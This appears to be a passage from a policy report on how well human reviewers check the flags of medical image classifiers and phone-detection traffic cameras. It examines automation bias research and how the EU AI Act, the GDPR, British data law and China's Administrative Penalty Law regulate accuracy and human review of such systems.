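Forcing people to slow down didn't work, which suggests that a review shouldn't be judged only by the time spent on each image. But some misses come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer. With realistic X-ray images of luggage, though, being able to correct an answer doesn't eliminate the prevalence effect.

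Two people searching together differ from two independent reviewers. Independent double reading finds more cancers than single reading, as the Danish mammography figures showed, but none of these experiments tested whether a second reviewer catches the false flags that the first one approved.

According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability for each AI output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. He and his colleagues didn't test these ideas. Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities, and the uncertain predictions did harm. This makes displaying uncertainty look much less promising, though it isn't a direct test of the proposal because no group saw the same predictions without probabilities. Hiding the uncertain predictions might work better.

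Agarwal and colleagues propose sending each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. They calculated that this would be best for most patients, and that a radiologist using AI should handle only a minority. The calculation uses real decisions from the experiment, but they haven't tried the arrangement in a clinic. MASAI tested a milder version, in which the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram.

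Chen's team recommends setting thresholds so that software misses fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. This takes readers more time, as median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off and that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without it, which would reveal any loss of skill.

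### Does human review legitimise bad software?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policy documents, 23 of which were passed or proposed laws. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement on an individual case, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

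Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. Yet the policies make it acceptable for a government to use a faulty algorithm, because a person is officially in control. The government and its supplier can then blame that person when something goes wrong. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) adds that tight schedules and large numbers of cases also make oversight difficult.

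Green's first step is too pessimistic about traffic enforcement. Reviewers in Queensland, Victoria and Athens rejected a great many bad flags that would otherwise have led to fines. They can often check a photograph by looking for the phone, whereas many of Green's examples are predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check by looking at the defendant.

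But this reply doesn't address his second step. Human review makes it acceptable to run software whose flags are mostly wrong. That's fine if reviewers approve very few of the wrong flags, but a high rejection rate doesn't show that they do. New York could say that a person had checked every bus-lane ticket, but about 3,800 of those tickets were wrong.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review the justification, and the agency could start only after democratic approval. Green doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and let the algorithm decide. His proposal is reasonable even to someone who thinks traffic reviewers are good at their job, because the agency would have to measure how good they are.

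### What remains unmeasured for traffic reviewers

None of these experiments had people check traffic photographs, and no published experiment seems to have done so. We therefore don't know what share of false phone or seatbelt flags reviewers approve, how that share changes when most flags are right, or how often two reviewers make the same mistake.

An agency could answer all of these questions with staged photographs like those suggested for testing British cameras. It would randomly assign reviewers to queues in which 5%, 50% or 90% of flags are correct, have two people judge each image separately, and compare the share of false flags approved in each queue. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% approval rate from a 2% rate, it would need about 2,300 false flags in each queue, or somewhat more because each reviewer's mistakes tend to be alike. The queue where 90% of flags are correct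 would therefore need about 23,000 images, roughly what Victoria's reviewers receive in four days.

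## What the EU's AI Act and laws on automated decisions require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires most medical image classifiers to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and effective human oversight. It doesn't explicitly require anyone to run an experiment like this or to measure how many incorrect flags reviewers approve. Cameras that detect drivers using phones probably fall outside the accuracy and oversight requirements, so European drivers must rely mainly on older data protection laws, which limit decisions made without human involvement.

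### Two ways to be high-risk

Apart from a few bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU product law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second is if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A use that isn't on that list doesn't qualify under this second route unless the Commission formally adds it, even if errors are common.

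The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how it interprets both routes to high-risk classification. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 (Salgado Areias and Sousa Costa, *Classification of high risk AI systems*, 2026). Even the final guidelines won't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

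### How medical software becomes high-risk

Software that reads mammograms for signs of cancer is itself a medical device, so no one needs to decide whether it is a safety component of another product. The European Commission treats an AI system as a product if a company sells it independently, it has its own purpose, and a law listed in Annex I of the AI Act regulates it directly.

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment, its Rule 11 sets the class by the harm that a decision based on the information could cause:

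| Harm that the decision could cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| A serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves. From class IIa upwards, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the job. Diagnostic software is at least class IIa, so nearly every medical classifier described so far would be high-risk if sold in the EU. (DERM, the skin cancer software, already has a class III certificate.)

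The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence that a device works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Like the American device rules, it sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity.

### Accuracy without a number

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy figure. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose.

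A single minimum accuracy for all classifiers would make little sense. For tuberculosis screening in places with no alternative, WHO accepts a much lower sensitivity than anyone should accept from software that replaces a dermatologist. A classifier's measured accuracy would also depend heavily on the test, as it did for IDx-DR.

Article 15's weakness is that it gives providers a lot of freedom in choosing which accuracy measures to declare. A provider could choose a flattering one, such as Skin Analytics' 99.5% for ruling out skin cancer, or a sensitivity that leaves out cancers found later. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe known circumstances that affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

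Technical standards may do more than Article 15 itself to determine what "appropriate" means, because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

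### Being aware of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The deployer must follow the system's instructions, monitor its performance and keep the automatic logs under the deployer's control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

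Experiments suggest that awareness is a weak remedy. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had trained with the AI beforehand and still combined its predictions badly with their own readings. A hospital could appoint well-trained overseers, as Article 26 requires, and never find out how many wrong suggestions they accept. Article 14 doesn't mention testing for this, but a regulator might ask for it because the article requires oversight measures to match the risks.

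### Does a person have to look at every image?

The Act requires people to check individual results from one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule doesn't apply to police, border or asylum uses if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

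This is close to Victoria's two-person rule for phone cameras, but the Act has no equivalent for mammograms or any other medical image.

The legislators explicitly required a check of each result for biometric identification, so they presumably didn't mean Article 14 to require one everywhere else. The Act therefore seems to allow a system to read images autonomously if a competent person monitors it and can stop it. For a system like IDx-DR, that person should probably be a specialist who checks a sample of the cleared photographs, because a family doctor can't tell which negative results to override.

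### Is a phone camera a law enforcement system?

Annex III lists five high-risk uses in law enforcement. Two of them, predicting who will become a victim of crime and detecting lies, clearly don't cover phone-detection cameras, but the other three might.

One of the law enforcement uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk is evaluating the reliability of evidence. The European Commission interprets this as checking whether evidence is authentic and trustworthy, such as whether someone has manipulated a photograph. A camera that detects drivers using phones produces evidence but doesn't assess its reliability.

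Another is assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. The Commission's examples are all predictions of future behaviour, such as whether a detained teenager will commit another crime, whereas a classifier's score can be read as the probability that a driver is offending at that moment.

Profiling people while detecting criminal offences is the hardest category to rule out. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The Commission includes behaviour among those aspects, and holding a phone at the wheel is behaviour. The strongest argument against calling this profiling is that the software doesn't use the photograph to draw conclusions about what the driver is like or will do next. The Commission notes that simply sorting people by characteristics such as age or height isn't necessarily profiling.

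The draft guidelines' examples of police systems that generally aren't high-risk include software that checks for breaches of road safety rules, including smartphone use while driving. The guidelines also state that such software doesn't count as biometrics.

The Commission explains in general terms that the listed uses are mainly those in which AI is applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions. That explanation fits this example badly, because phone-detection cameras meet both criteria. In Athens, the police look only at the drivers whom the software has flagged, and a driver can lose his licence for a month. Limiting the list to predictions and judgements about a person's character would be more coherent, but it would still exclude a use in which most flags turn out to be wrong.

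The Commission excludes administrative offences from the law enforcement category, but a country's own label doesn't by itself determine whether an offence is criminal. "Criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, and the Court of Justice considers the offence's classification in national law, its nature and the severity of the penalty.

### Or a road traffic system?

Annex III also covers safety components used to manage and operate road traffic. The Commission limits this category to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as critical entities. The component must also protect safety directly. Software that adjusts traffic lights to suit traffic would qualify, but software that only analyses traffic flow would not.

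A phone-detection camera run by the police fails the first condition. It arguably meets the second, because its purpose is to prevent crashes, and under the definition that the Omnibus added, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety. But the component has to perform that function for the product or system it belongs to. Although a fine that arrives weeks later may change how somebody drives, the traffic lights, bridges and tunnels work as before if the camera breaks down.

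If the final guidelines keep this reading, the makers of Athens' cameras won't have to declare the software's accuracy under Article 15, and the police won't have to meet the Act's standards for reviewers. The accuracy declaration matters more for this report, because none of the traffic agencies described earlier has published its software's sensitivity or specificity.

### Can human review take a system off the list?

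Even if legislators added phone-detection cameras to Annex III, Article 6(3) would exempt any system that only performs a preparatory task. A vendor could argue that its system qualifies because it only flags images and a police officer makes the decision.

The European Commission's draft guidelines mostly rule out treating a classifier that detects drivers holding phones as a system for preparatory tasks. Those are tasks such as indexing, searching or supplying general information. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case doesn't qualify, and "phone in hand" is an evaluation of one driver's case. The Commission also says that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

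The draft isn't entirely consistent about this. It exempts software that helps decide where to station firefighters in advance, because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its output. The vendor could argue that the police do the same. But the Commission also wants the exemption read narrowly, and the stricter reading makes more sense for fines. Otherwise the software might be exempt from the rules on accuracy and oversight even if its reviewer approved every flag.

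The exemption from the high-risk rules covers only systems listed in Annex III, so a manufacturer of mammography software can't claim it on the grounds that a radiologist makes the final decision.

### Neither the patient nor the driver gets an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions that harm them. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III and excludes critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic, according to the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

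Article 86 gives no right to an explanation when a system is high-risk through Annex I. Most medical classifiers are in this group, so a woman whose cancer one of them missed has no such right. A driver fined because of a camera that detects phone use doesn't have it either, since the camera isn't high-risk. The driver would gain the right if the camera were classed under law enforcement, unless another law restricted that right, but not if it were classed under road traffic.

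The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where this older right doesn't apply. But the GDPR right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement, so if a person genuinely reviews the image, someone affected by a medical classifier or a phone-detection camera may have neither right.

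In practice, an explanation of the software might not help a driver much. The Athens driver with the black seat belt wanted a sharper image or a different frame, so the ordinary right to see one's personal data could be more useful to him, though the police can restrict it in some circumstances.

### New dates after the Digital Omnibus

The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). It postponed the high-risk rules:

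| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. This exemption covers the model rather than the individual copy, so a company that has sold one copy before August 2028 can keep selling the same version afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

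This gives manufacturers a reason to leave old software alone, though probably not a very strong one, because a company that stopped updating its product to avoid the Act would soon fall behind its competitors. The AI models in Vara, the mammography software in the German study, changed three times during the study. It is harder to say whether retraining a network on new images counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a product could become quite different over several years without ever having to meet the new rules.

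The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. It left medical devices where they were, but the European Parliament and Council added a provision that could reduce the Act's effect on them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits can cover Articles 14 and 15, so medical software might become exempt from parts of the rules on oversight and accuracy. Hospitals will keep their duties as users because the limits can't cover Article 26.

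Whether that would matter depends on what the Commission considers equivalent. The Medical Device Regulation already requires evidence of performance but doesn't mention automation bias, so protection would be hard to call equivalent if that part of Article 14 were dropped.

### Decisions made without a person

The AI Act doesn't address cameras that detect drivers using phones, but other regulation still applies to them. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions made with explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

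A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police work. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

Whether the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive governs a traffic fine depends on who processes the data and why. The directive applies when the police, or another body with law enforcement powers, process data to detect or prosecute criminal offences. A country can't avoid it just by calling the offence administrative. In a 2021 case about Latvian penalty points, the Court of Justice treated traffic offences as criminal for data protection purposes, although Latvian law classed them as administrative. But it applied the GDPR because the road safety agency that disclosed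 the points wasn't acting as a law enforcement authority. A police fine for using a phone while driving will therefore usually fall under the directive, while a parking charge handled by a city's administrative staff may well fall under the GDPR.

The difference is small for drivers. A fine clearly has a legal effect, so both laws forbid fully automated fines unless legislation allows them, and both let a country pass such legislation. Greece could in principle let its cameras issue fines without prior human review, as long as the law had proper safeguards and drivers could get a person involved afterwards. Most of those fines would be ones that the police now reject, and a right to human intervention is poor protection on that scale because many drivers would pay without using it.

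Medical images are subject to stricter rules because they are health data. Under the GDPR, a solely automated decision based on health data requires suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Sending a patient home based only on the software's result probably counts as a decision that significantly affects them. A European clinic that wanted software like ChestLink to clear X-rays by itself would therefore need one of these legal grounds, even if the software were accurate.

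### When the human only adopts the score

Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a decision is still "solely automated" if a person simply approves whatever the software suggests. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because the banks that used its scores decided whether to lend. If the court had accepted that argument, neither company would have had to answer for the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

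A traffic vendor that sends flags to the police is in a similar position to SCHUFA. But the police in Athens fined only 12.9% of the flagged drivers whose cases they reviewed, so they weren't just adopting the software's conclusion. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is much closer to doing that.

The test becomes harder to apply as software improves. Suppose 98% of a camera's flags are right. A perfect reviewer would approve 980 of every 1,000 flags, and a reviewer who never looked at the pictures would approve all 1,000. Both approval rates would suggest that the police draw strongly on the software, although the first reviewer is doing what the law requires. To tell the two reviewers apart, a court would need to know how each handled the 20 false flags, and getting that evidence would require something like the staged photographs suggested earlier.

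The same difficulty arises when radiologists agree with software that has tagged a mammogram as normal. They should nearly always agree, because nearly all such mammograms are normal. In the German study, they spent 16 seconds on each one, which is consistent with either checking the image or trusting the tag.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU and then loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" much further. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts.

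The larger change is that an organisation no longer needs one of the GDPR's special grounds to make a solely automated decision using ordinary personal data. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act has parallel rules for the police. Data protection law therefore gives a British police force more freedom to automate than a Greek one, though the British force would still have to prove a contested offence in court.

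For health data, the restrictions remain close to the EU's. An NHS hospital that lets DERM remove a patient from the urgent cancer pathway without a clinician's review presumably needs explicit consent or a legal basis with a substantial public interest. The proposal to let software clear about 90% of normal eye photographs without a human grader would raise the same question.

Defining solely automated decisions as those without meaningful human involvement is an improvement, because it makes clear that a person pressing "approve" isn't enough to count as human review. The Act would be better still if it required organisations to show which errors their reviewers catch.

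### China requires checks of both the camera and the record

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in force in its current form since July 2021, is much more specific about cameras. It applies whenever an authority uses electronic monitoring equipment to collect evidence for an administrative penalty, whether or not the equipment uses AI.

Before use, the equipment must pass legal and technical reviews, which must ensure that it meets the relevant standards, stands in a reasonable place and is clearly marked. The authority must also publish the equipment's location. Each record of an offence must be true, clear, complete and accurate, and the authority must check that it is. A record that the authority hasn't checked, or that fails the check, can't be used as evidence for a penalty.

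Britain's type approval focuses on the device, while Florida's requirement that police approve each school bus video focuses on the record. China's Article 41 covers both. A proper legal review should have caught Canberra's outdated authorisation before the first seatbelt fine. The requirement for a complete record might also have helped in England, where the camera's file contained a correct speed but no independent record of the limit on the sign. Article 41 doesn't guarantee that Chinese authorities carry out these reviews carefully.

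Like the AI Act, Article 41 sets no maximum error rate. It doesn't require two reviewers, or even state that a person must do the examination, so an authority might try to use a second program. But an authority that skips the examination rightly loses its evidence, and the driver doesn't have to prove that the software was wrong.

The article also requires authorities to tell people promptly about the alleged offence and make it easy for them to look up the record and respond. A similar rule would have helped drivers in Miami-Dade, who waited months for hearings that nobody had scheduled.
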